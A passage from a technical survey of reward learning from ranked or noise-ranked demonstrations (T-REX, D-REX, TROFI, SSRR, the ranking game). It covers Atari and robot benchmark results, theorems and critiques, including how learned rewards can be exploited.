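For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full games played by partly trained PPO agents and ranked them by score. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward model could not rely on them. For every game except Enduro, the model learned from 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. On Enduro, an agent trained on a reward learned from short segments scored no points, so they used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games and kept only one frame in every three to six. They then trained a PPO agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames in every game.

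The last two columns of the table show what happened when crowd workers compared the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Crowd labels that were correct | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
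| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These scores somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs.

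In Breakout, the gain seems to come from a sensible reward. Among the frames Brown and colleagues examined, the reward model predicted the highest reward for one with many bricks gone and the lowest for one with the wall intact. In Space Invaders, it predicted the highest reward for a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

The Q*bert score is much weaker evidence for extrapolation. The policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration because PPO found a repeatable way to lure an enemy, Coily, off the edge of the board for points, a trick that none of the demonstrations showed. The reward model hadn't learned what makes one game of Q*bert better than another, and its reward correlated poorly with the true score on better play.

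In Pong, the reward model gave higher reward to long games in which neither side led by much, similar to the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw. In Hero, the policy scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player must get through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people. *SPLASH!* (2025), which presents a method for long tasks, also lists Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as games in which T-REX has trouble learning a good reward.

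The fixed reward may be part of the problem. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that a policy trained on such a reward can reach states that appear in no demonstration, where the reward model's predictions may be wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues froze their reward models, they saw agents exploit such errors in the game Hero.

Better players also tend to last longer, so the learned reward may partly be a reward for staying alive. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, found evidence of this with Bayesian REX, a method that infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They reused the 12 T-REX demonstrations for each of five games and got higher scores than T-REX in three. In Beam Rider, a policy that never did anything survived until the emulator timed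 out after 99,994 steps. Its average predicted return under the inferred rewards was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game, but its true score was zero. Predictions for the idle policy varied enormously across the plausible rewards, which would have been a warning sign that a single reward model like T-REX's does not provide.

### How much human input it saved

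T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons for each Atari game, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used thousands. It also learned from much worse demonstrations. T-REX scored higher than their agents that learned from demonstrations and preferences in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, but lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. The two studies used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

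The main experiments used no human input. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward and were ranked by their true return. This gave T-REX an evenly graded series of attempts from bad to mediocre, which a person might find hard to produce on purpose.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on human demonstrations in five games, with 12 recordings of novice players in each. T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). The human demonstrations were ranked by game score, and the crowd workers compared games played by machines, so no experiment combined human demonstrations with human rankings.

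### How accurate the ranking has to be

To test how many ranking mistakes the method tolerates, Brown and colleagues took the nine Hopper demonstrations in the correct order and repeatedly swapped random neighbours. Performance stayed good until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, which is only five or six of the 36 pairs. These swaps tend to confuse demonstrations of similar quality, as people probably do too, so the test shows little about how the method handles a judge who mistakes one of the best demonstrations for one of the worst.

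The crowd labels were a harder test. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched two games side by side and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six votes for each pair, kept the majority answer, and dropped pairs without one. With 66 pairs, this took at least 396 votes per game. They report that the resulting labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although the figure for Enduro was 58.6%. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

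Label accuracy did not predict the policy's performance well. Beam Rider had the second-least accurate labels, but its policy did slightly better than with the true ranking. In Pong, nearly 80% of the labels were right, but the score fell from −2 to −13. Wrong labels probably do little harm when two demonstrations are nearly equal, but can reverse what the model learns when one is clearly better. Variation between training runs could also explain some of these differences.

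Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, using the order in which PPO had produced them and assuming that a learner improves with practice. The resulting policies still beat the best demonstration in every HalfCheetah and Hopper setting, although they fell well short of those trained on true rankings in two of the three Hopper settings. These rankings needed no labels, but they depended on the true reward because PPO improved by training on it. A person practising a task would be a more realistic source of ranked demonstrations, as long as the person gets better.

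### TROFI: the same recipe on stored data

T-REX's loss is still in use. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses it to learn rewards for AI agents in businesses. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) applied T-REX to *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without further interaction with the environment. Most of them work at Electronic Arts, a video game company, and they point out that game studios have large collections of recorded play but often no reward function.

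TROFI ranks a sample of the stored trajectories, trains a T-REX reward model on random segments of them, and uses the model to assign a reward to every step in the full dataset. It then trains a policy with TD3+BC, an existing offline algorithm. For a stored state s and action a, the policy π maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q estimates the future reward after an action. The second term penalises departures from the stored action, because Q is unreliable for actions that the dataset doesn't contain. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so multiplying every Q value by ten leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged. This suits a learned reward, whose scale the ranking doesn't determine.

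Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 standard datasets, covering three simulated robots at four levels of data quality. They ranked trajectories by true return in place of human judgement. The table shows the sum of the normalised scores over all 12 datasets.

| Training signal | Total score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 992 |
| TROFI, best share for each dataset | 1,017 |
| TROFI, all trajectories ranked | 960 |
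| TROFI, 50% ranked | 987 |
| TROFI, 10% ranked | 971 |
| TROFI, 5% ranked | 963 |
| Behavioural cloning | 583 |
| Constant reward | 436 |

TROFI's headline score of 1,017 is higher than the true reward's, but it comes from choosing the best of the four shares of ranked trajectories separately for each dataset. With any single share, TROFI does slightly worse than the true reward. That is still a strong result, since 5% of a Hopper dataset can be as few as ten trajectories. Ranking more trajectories didn't reliably help, and Sestini and colleagues have no explanation for this.

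Shuffling the positions of 20% of the ranked trajectories, to simulate human mistakes, lowered the score on one HalfCheetah dataset only from 92.5 to 90.0. In a 3D video game, the score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but scores in that game hardly depend on the reward. The true reward scored 34.4 there, behavioural cloning 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1.

TROFI beat training on the true reward by a wide margin on some datasets, such as one for Hopper (80.3 against 59.3). The learned reward can't describe the task better than the true reward that produced its labels, but Sestini and colleagues suggest that it makes Q easier to estimate. On a HalfCheetah dataset where TROFI did better, Q correlated at 0.56 with the future reward it was supposed to predict, compared with 0.14 when they trained on the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved performance on that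 dataset, which supports their explanation. However, they examined only four datasets, and on one of them TROFI did slightly better even though its Q values were less accurate.

Stored data can also make a bad reward look good, because an algorithm that stays close to good recorded behaviour will do well whatever the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this by replacing every reward in a dataset with the dataset's average. With a different offline algorithm from TROFI's, the constant reward scored 1,193 on a Hopper dataset, against 1,152 for the true reward. In a maze, where the stored trajectories headed for random goals, the constant reward scored only 31, against 135 for the true reward. In TROFI's test, a constant reward did much worse than the true reward, so rankings do seem to matter with TD3+BC.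 But that test may exaggerate their benefit, because a constant reward gives the algorithm little basis for preferring one action to another, so maximising Q mostly amplifies estimation errors. Behavioural cloning, which scored 583, is a fairer baseline.

TROFI failed on most of 12 further datasets, in which a robot hand opens doors, hammers nails and handles other objects. Its total score was below 130, compared with 707 for behavioural cloning. Training with the true reward did no better than TROFI, so the learned reward wasn't the main cause. When Sestini and colleagues kept TROFI's reward learning but replaced TD3+BC with another offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, the total rose to 588.

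## D-REX: producing rankings by adding noise to an imitator

T-REX needs demonstrations that visibly differ in quality and someone to rank them, so it cannot learn from a single demonstration or from several equally mediocre ones. Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed both requirements with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). D-REX imitates the demonstrator, adds varying amounts of noise to the imitation to produce worse behaviour, and ranks the results by noise level, with the least noisy ranked best.

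### Making the ranking

The method has four steps:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy, the clone, on the unranked demonstrations.
2. The clone acts in the environment at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and is otherwise the clone's own choice.
3. The algorithm labels each run as better than every noisier run. It doesn't compare runs at the same noise level.
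4. T-REX's procedure fits a reward model to segments of these runs, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on it.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels between 0.02 and 1, with 20 runs at each, which produced 4,000 ranked pairs of runs from ten demonstrations. For the simulated robots, they used 20 levels with five runs at each, which produced 4,750 pairs from a single demonstration.

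D-REX uses noise to identify which features of behaviour matter. If a robot moves more slowly as the noise rises, the reward model learns to reward speed. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets no weight. The weakness is that random actions have side effects, such as making a robot jerky, so a reward for smooth movement would fit the ranking even if smoothness is irrelevant to the task.

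Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions as well as its states, because it has to clone the policy. It also uses extra environment steps, but relatively few. If every robot run lasts as long as the 1,000-step demonstration, 100 runs take 100,000 steps, a tenth of the million used to train the final policy.

### When more noise doesn't mean worse behaviour

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than a random policy, and that adding more noise to the clone lowers its expected performance. If the first assumption fails, noise can improve the clone, which reverses the ranking.

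Brown and colleagues support the second assumption by calculating how often the clone makes mistakes as noise increases. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions. At noise level ε, the chance of a wrong action is then about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.8, this is 20% without noise, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. The derivation assumes that β is the same in every state and that states are independent of each other. It shows that mistakes become more frequent, but not quite that returns fall, because some mistakes don't affect the return and others end the game.

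The second assumption fails in Breakout. After losing a ball, the player has to press a button to release a new one, and a clone without noise may never press it. A clone with a little noise eventually presses it by accident, so it can score more than a noiseless one. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 0.02 instead of zero.

Brown and colleagues also added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. Without these, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen accumulating it. The recordings took almost no effort to make, but they add the task-specific assumption that doing nothing is bad. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the assumption could be wrong in very risky tasks.

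D-REX can also rank one run above another when both are equally bad, which happens in tasks with little room for error. Suppose a robot has to insert a plug, and any noise above 10% makes it miss. Runs at 20% and 80% noise then fail equally, but D-REX still labels the 20% run as better. To fit that label, the reward model has to rely on some other difference between the runs, such as jerkiness.

### When a learned reward can beat the demonstrator

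The main theorem behind D-REX gives a condition that guarantees a policy better than the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. In every state, the learned reward differs from the true one by at most e. A reward received t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is below 1. The condition is

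J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

J* is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under the true reward, and J_D is the demonstrator's return. d measures how differently the learned and optimal policies behave, as the largest gap between their expected discounted totals for any single feature.

If γ = 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 100. An error of e = 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side, and an error of 0.1 adds 20. An error of 0.5 adds 100, so the condition can't hold and the theorem guarantees nothing. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad, because the gap on the left is larger. But nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, and requiring a small d comes close to assuming that the learned policy is already nearly optimal.

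This theorem doesn't involve rankings. Brown and colleagues argue for those separately, in their Proposition 1, using a task with one choice between three actions. Suppose the resulting states are worth 1, 0 and −100, and the expert always chooses the first. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can return rewards of 1, 0 and 0, under which the expert is optimal. If the first action later stops working, an agent using these rewards has no reason to choose the second action over the third. A full ranking of the three outcomes forces the third reward below the second, but it doesn't determine by how much. Rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 would satisfy it.

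### Why seven comparisons are not enough

Each comparison says that the weights must satisfy w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0, where Φ_A and Φ_B are the feature totals of the better and the worse trajectory. Geometrically, the possible weights have to lie on one side of a plane, in a *half-space*. A random half-space eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after k of them a fraction of 1/2ᵏ is left. Removing x% of the ambiguity therefore takes

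k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons. For 90% this is 3.3, so four suffice, and for 99% it is 6.6, so seven suffice.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because ambiguity here means the volume of the set of possible weights. The last layer of the Atari reward model has 64 features, and in 64 dimensions, shrinking a set by 7% in every direction removes 99% of its volume. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many candidates, nearly all of them wrong, and that each comparison removes on average half of those left.

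D-REX's comparisons are not random either. Brown and colleagues concede that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. It would require trajectories of every kind, and the true reward to rank them. D-REX's runs all come from one clone, with and without added noise, so their feature differences tend to point the same way. If noise makes Hopper, the one-legged robot, both slower and less upright, the less noisy run in each pair is usually faster and more upright, so any positive weights on speed and uprightness fit the ranking. The first pair removes a lot of ambiguity, but thousands more like it don't determine how much speed is worth giving up to stay upright.

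Kim and colleagues add that the theory guarantees improvement over the demonstrator, but not recovery of the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. Rankings also provide no information when two demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks. Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. On datasets they constructed so that ranking-based rewards stay wrong, their method's error can be arbitrarily small. This is a worst-case result, and their method requires someone to know the limits, which is the sort of human input D-REX avoids.

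### Results on robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained PPO agents. The table gives average scores over 20 attempts, using the best of three training runs. The last column shows scores for PPO trained on a reward of +1 per step, which they tried only on the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | +1 per step |
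|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

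D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In five of the seven Atari games, even its worst attempt scored higher than the best demonstration. On Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX, whose scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. The Q*bert score again depends on a known loophole.

The last column matters because D-REX converts its predicted Atari rewards to positive numbers before training the policy, which favours long games whatever the model has learned. A plain reward for survival was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so D-REX's wins in those games are weak evidence that the ranking taught the model much. Enduro and Seaquest are much better evidence, because an idle player can keep either game going indefinitely. Rewarding survival taught the agent almost nothing in these two games, while D-REX learned to play.

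Noise level tracked true return well on average. Brown and colleagues plotted the clone's score against ε and found a nearly steady decline to the level of random play. They don't give the share of pairs that noise level ranked correctly, and single runs follow the noise ordering less closely than averages do. For the robots, they discarded pairs with noise levels less than 0.3 apart, which stabilised training by removing bad labels. This rule throws out 85 of the 190 pairings of levels. They didn't train on the same runs ranked by true return, which would have shown how much the remaining errors hurt performance.

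### SSRR: fitting the curve instead of the order

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this makes the reward model misrepresent how performance declines. If three runs with increasing noise have predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and r₁ and r₃ are held fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. With the other two runs at 0% and 100% noise, the middle run therefore gets the same predicted return whether its noise level is 50% or 1%.

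The proof treats each return as a number that the algorithm can set freely. A real reward model adds up predictions for individual states, and a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a run with none, so the network would probably give them similar returns anyway. The objection is therefore weaker in practice than on paper, but the decline is indeed far from a straight line. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the returns almost perfectly:

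σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

The average R², the share of variation that the curve explains, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Some of that advantage comes from the curve's four adjustable numbers. If these are c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.4 and y₀ = 0, the return drops from 982 without noise to 881 at a noise level of 0.2 and 500 at 0.4, and barely changes after 0.8.

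Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), fits this curve to rough estimates of the returns because the true returns are unavailable. It first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy together with a reward that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the AIRL reward, and fits the curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward model so that each run's predicted return matches the curve at that run's noise level. A variant, Noisy-AIRL, also adds noise during AIRL training to make the scores more reliable for noisy behaviour.

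Chen and colleagues tested both ways of learning the reward on the same sets of noisy runs. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns.

| Robot | D-REX, runs from a clone | SSRR, runs from a clone | D-REX, runs from Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, runs from Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

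On Hopper, the better noisy runs account for nearly all of the improvement, and the curve adds only 0.06. On Ant, the improvement comes from the curve, but only with runs from Noisy-AIRL. With runs from a clone, SSRR is hardly better than D-REX in any environment. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for earlier work overstates D-REX's performance, because for Hopper it uses D-REX with runs from plain AIRL rather than from a clone.

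Policies trained on the full method's rewards earned 2,853 on HalfCheetah (compared with 1,619 for D-REX), 3,298 on Hopper (1,574) and 3,944 on Ant (2,185). The demonstrations averaged between 1,085 and 1,157. For both methods, Chen and colleagues used whichever of five reward models correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible in a task where the true reward is unknown.

They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. They couldn't send random speeds to the arm's joints, so they added smooth disturbances of nine sizes to its movements. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL, and its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations.

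### Ranking by noise and by time since 2025

A more recent method, *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), also uses noise-based comparisons, in this case to choose between reward functions that a language model has written as code. A candidate scores well if it gives an expert's trajectory a higher return than it gives stored trajectories and noisy copies of the expert's. *PROF* adds the noise to the recorded observations and actions, so it needs no new runs, but the copies show behaviour that never happened. If the reward is forward speed, for instance, random errors in the recorded speeds mostly cancel out, and the copy gets about the same return as the original. *PROF* leaves the final step of each copy untouched, because noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse. It matches or beats earlier methods on many standard datasets. This is only indirect evidence that adding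 noise makes a trajectory worse, because half of each candidate's score comes from comparisons with real stored behaviour.

T-REX's other automatic ranking used a learner's progress during training. Several recent methods instead use progress within a single attempt. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns to predict how far apart in time two frames of an expert video are, and treats pairs in reverse order as a stand-in for bad behaviour. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) creates preference pairs from progress scores and drops those with nearly equal scores, much as D-REX drops pairs with similar noise levels. Its progress score can never fall over time, so a setback leaves it unchanged.

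Time order has proved unreliable for judging progress at individual moments. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event2Reward* that a model that learns progress from elapsed time may reward a robot for the action that makes it drop a cup. They add comparisons within real attempts, for example ranking progress after the drop below progress both before it and after the robot picks the cup up again. On three precise insertion tasks with real robots, success after 30 minutes of training was 60.0%, compared with 37.8% for the best rival learned reward. But unlike comparisons based on time order, these require labelling, and a language model and human annotators had to mark the events in a large collection of recordings.

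The problem is also widespread in existing reward models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The robot lost progress at least once in over half of the recorded attempts, and none of the evaluators detected these losses reliably. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed losses and false alarms, was 0.37 out of 1. Some evaluators were much better at judging complete attempts. The tenth of attempts they scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth. Ordering whole attempts, as D-REX does, therefore looks safer than assuming that later moments in an attempt are always better than earlier ones.

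## The ranking game: an expert demonstration combined with rankings of weaker behaviour

T-REX and D-REX infer what good behaviour looks like from the differences between poor attempts. An expert demonstration would make this inference much less uncertain, but T-REX would treat it as just another ranked trajectory. Imitation methods such as GAIL copy an expert but can't use the information that one poor attempt is better than another.

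*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations and rankings in a single loss function. Ibarz and colleagues and Palan and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with comparisons, but their systems need a person to answer questions during training. The ranking game needs only an expert demonstration and, for harder tasks, a ranking of stored behaviour made in advance.

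Most of the experiments are about learning from observation, where the learner has to discover by trial and error which actions lead to the expert's states. This makes exploration harder than with a full demonstration.

### Two players

The players in the ranking game are two training procedures. One fits a reward model to a set of rankings, and the other trains a policy to maximise the predicted rewards. This is a game in the mathematical sense because each player's best choice depends on the other's.

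The rankings compare *visitation distributions*. The visitation distribution of a policy, written ρ, is the share of time that the policy spends in each state. A reward function satisfies a ranking if its average over the better behaviour is at least as high as its average over the worse behaviour. In the basic version of the game, training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states it visits.
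2. The algorithm ranks the expert's behaviour above this recorded behaviour.
3. It trains the reward model on that ranking.
4. It improves the policy with reinforcement learning on the new reward.

The label in step 2 takes no extra effort to obtain, and it is correct unless the learner outperforms the expert, in which case it would push the learner's performance back down. The ranking game is therefore meant to match an expert, while T-REX is meant to outperform its demonstrators.

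Several older methods are special cases of the ranking game. If the only ranking puts the expert above the learner and the loss is adversarial, the game becomes GAIL or a related method. If the rankings cover only stored behaviour and the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, it becomes T-REX.

### The adversarial loss and L_k

Adversarial methods look for the reward function that makes the expert's advantage over the learner as large as possible, and then train the policy to reduce that advantage. Write E_ρ[R] for the average reward over the states in ρ, ρE for the expert's visitation distribution and ρπ for the learner's. The reward model then maximises

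E_ρE[R] − E_ρπ[R].

The reward gap has no maximum unless something limits the rewards, because multiplying the reward function by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. Practical methods add a penalty or a cap.

Sikchi and colleagues replace this objective with a regression loss called L_k. It pulls the reward of every state in the worse behaviour towards 0 and the reward of every state in the better behaviour towards a chosen number k:

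L_k = E_ρπ[R(s)²] + E_ρE[(R(s) − k)²].

The two targets conflict in states that both the learner and the expert visit. A single state s contributes ρπR² + ρE(R − k)² to the loss, where ρπ and ρE are now the shares of time spent in that state. The derivative with respect to R is 2ρπR + 2ρE(R − k), and setting it to zero gives the best reward for the state:

R\* = kρE / (ρE + ρπ).

Suppose k = 10, and the expert spends 30% of its time in a state and the learner 10%. The reward that minimises the loss is then 10 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 7.5. With this reward, the state adds 7.5 to the loss, whereas a reward of 5 or 10 would add 10. A state that only the expert visits gets a reward of 10, and one that only the learner visits gets 0.

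The two losses behave very differently as the learner improves. In a hypothetical environment with only two states, A and B, the expert spends 30% of its time in A and 70% in B. The table gives the rewards that would minimise each loss exactly, with the adversarial rewards capped at ±10.

| Learner's time in A and B | Adversarial rewards for A and B | L_k rewards for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 90% | +10, −10 | 7.50, 4.38 |
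| 29%, 71% | +10, −10 | 5.08, 4.96 |
| 30%, 70% | any | 5.00, 5.00 |
| 40%, 60% | −10, +10 | 4.29, 5.38 |

The adversarial reward doesn't depend on the size of the difference. It pushes the learner towards A equally hard whether the learner is one percentage point short or 20, and it reverses completely if the learner overshoots. The L_k reward shrinks as the difference shrinks. In practice the contrast is weaker, because reward networks learn gradually and don't reach either solution exactly.

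With L_k, the policy still has to change slowly. A policy that fully maximised the rewards in the first row would spend all its time in A, because 7.50 is more than 4.38. The next reward model would then give A only 2.31 and B the full 10.

For a single pair of behaviours, the reward that minimises L_k always gets the ranking right. The expert's average advantage under this reward is

(k/2) × Σ (ρE − ρπ)² / (ρE + ρπ),

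where the sum runs over all states. This can't be negative, and it equals k only when the two behaviours have no states in common. In the first row of the table, it is 0.625. The sum also measures how different the two distributions are, so a policy that keeps reducing the gap while the reward model keeps up moves towards the expert's behaviour.

Sikchi and colleagues note that least-squares generative adversarial networks train with a loss similar to theirs, and that SQIL, an earlier imitation method, corresponds to a version of their loss with k = 1 and fixed rewards instead of learned ones. Using the loss for rankings from several sources is new.

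Because the targets are never negative, an agent could collect reward just by surviving, as some D-REX agents did. To prevent this, the researchers pad every attempt that ends early to full length with a special end state. If the learner falls over and the expert doesn't, only the learner visits the end state, and that state's target reward is 0.

### Why the final reward is hard to reuse

Once the learner matches the expert, ρπ equals ρE and the best reward is k/2 in every state they visit. With k = 10, standing up, stumbling and running would all earn 5 if the expert did them, so the final reward no longer shows what the expert was trying to achieve.

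The formula gives no value for states that neither of them visits. The network still outputs a number there, but that number comes from earlier training and from similarity to other states. A new agent trained from scratch on the final reward would start out in those states.

Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method learned effective policies but not reusable, robust reward functions. The flattening is probably a large part of the reason. It doesn't matter for training the original policy, because the reward only has to guide that policy and changes along with it. But the method is a poor choice for learning a reward once and then using it on a different robot.

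### The performance bound

The main theorem limits how far the learner can fall short of the expert when neither player has much room to improve. J is the expected return under the expert's true reward, which lies between 0 and R_E. The bound is

|J(expert) − J(learner)| ≤ (4R_E / (1 − γ)) × √( ((1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√(2ε_r)) / k ).

ε_π is how far the policy's learned return falls short of the best possible one, ε_r measures the reward model's error from limited data, and R_max is the largest reward the model can assign. As before, γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. The paper's main text leaves out the 2 in the inner square root, but the proof in its appendix includes it.

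If both errors are zero, the learner performs as well as the expert. For realistic errors, the bound is too loose to be useful. True returns can't exceed R_E / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the fraction under the outer root is below 1/16. Suppose γ = 0.99, k = R_max = 10 and the reward model is perfect. The highest possible learned return is 1,000. A policy that falls 10 short of the best one has ε_π = 10, and the fraction is 0.01 × 10 / 10 = 0.01. The theorem then allows a loss of 40% of the highest possible true return. If instead the policy is perfect and ε_r is 0.0001, the allowed loss is about 95%.

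Scaling up the learned rewards to allow a larger k does not tighten the bound, even though k is in the denominator. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies k, R_max and ε_π by c, and the factor cancels. In the first example, doubling the rewards gives 0.01 × 20 / 20, which is still 0.01. The bound improves only if k rises relative to R_max, and that ratio is highest when the two are equal, as Sikchi and colleagues set them in their tests of k.

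The choice of k nevertheless had a large effect on learning speed. Intermediate values worked well, and 10 was the best of those tested. The benefit must therefore come from optimisation rather than from a better guarantee. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that large rewards make the learning problem less smooth, while small rewards leave the values of different actions so close together that estimation errors can change which action appears best. The policy learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), also gives a bonus for varied actions, so the scale of the rewards may determine how much influence that bonus has.

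### Which player leads

If both players update at the same time, each keeps adapting to an outdated version of the other. Sikchi and colleagues instead treat training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses first, knowing that a follower will respond as well as it can. This leads to two algorithms:

- **Policy as leader (PAL).** The reward model trains until it fits the current policy's behaviour, and then the policy changes a little. The algorithm discards data from earlier policies.
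- **Reward as leader (RAL).** The reward model trains on the behaviour of every policy so far, so each new batch changes it only slightly. In theory, the policy then gets close to its best response before the next reward update.

In practice, long rounds of policy training slowed learning because the policy spent too many environment steps on an old reward. Sikchi and colleagues ended up using the same number of policy updates per round for PAL and RAL, so the two differ mainly in whether the reward model is trained on old behaviour.

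Because RAL keeps old data, ρπ in the formula for R\* becomes the average over all past policies. If the learner now spends 30% of its time in a state, as the expert does, but its historical average is still 10%, the reward stays at 7.5 instead of falling to 5. RAL's reward should therefore keep more information about the task, but Sikchi and colleagues don't exempt it when they say the rewards aren't reusable.

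The experiments compared PAL and RAL on Hopper by changing the problem after 100,000 steps. When new demonstrations showed the robot hopping backwards, PAL adapted faster, because RAL had to unlearn comparisons based on the old goal. When the robot instead became 1.2 times as heavy, RAL adapted faster. The goal hadn't changed, so a reward trained on a wide range of past behaviour was still useful. These results fit the theory, but they come from one test of each kind on one robot.

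### Imitating a single demonstration

The main experiments used simulated robots that have to move forward. Each method received the states from one expert trajectory, produced by an agent trained with SAC on the true reward. The experiments used no human labels or rankings of stored behaviour, but the ranking game generated extra comparisons by interpolating between the learner's and the expert's trajectories.

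Sikchi and colleagues also ran a control that kept their training set-up but replaced L_k with the adversarial loss. The table gives scores after two million environment steps, averaged over five training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. OPOLO and f-IRL are earlier methods for learning from observation.

| Robot | f-IRL | OPOLO | Adversarial, PAL | Adversarial, RAL | Ranking game, PAL | Ranking game, RAL |
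|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 103.89 | 98.64 | 105.93 | 100.35 | 98.83 | 99.31 |
| Hopper | 97.45 | 89.56 | 86.47 | 92.34 | 87.14 | 99.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.06 | 88.92 | 90.65 | 96.80 | 94.05 | 101.14 |
| Walker | 101.16 | 79.19 | 75.60 | 94.41 | 93.88 | 93.24 |
| Ant | 71.18 | 93.37 | 82.40 | 78.06 | 98.93 | 93.21 |
| Humanoid | 77.93 | 24.87 | 94.49 | 91.27 | 96.84 | 94.45 |

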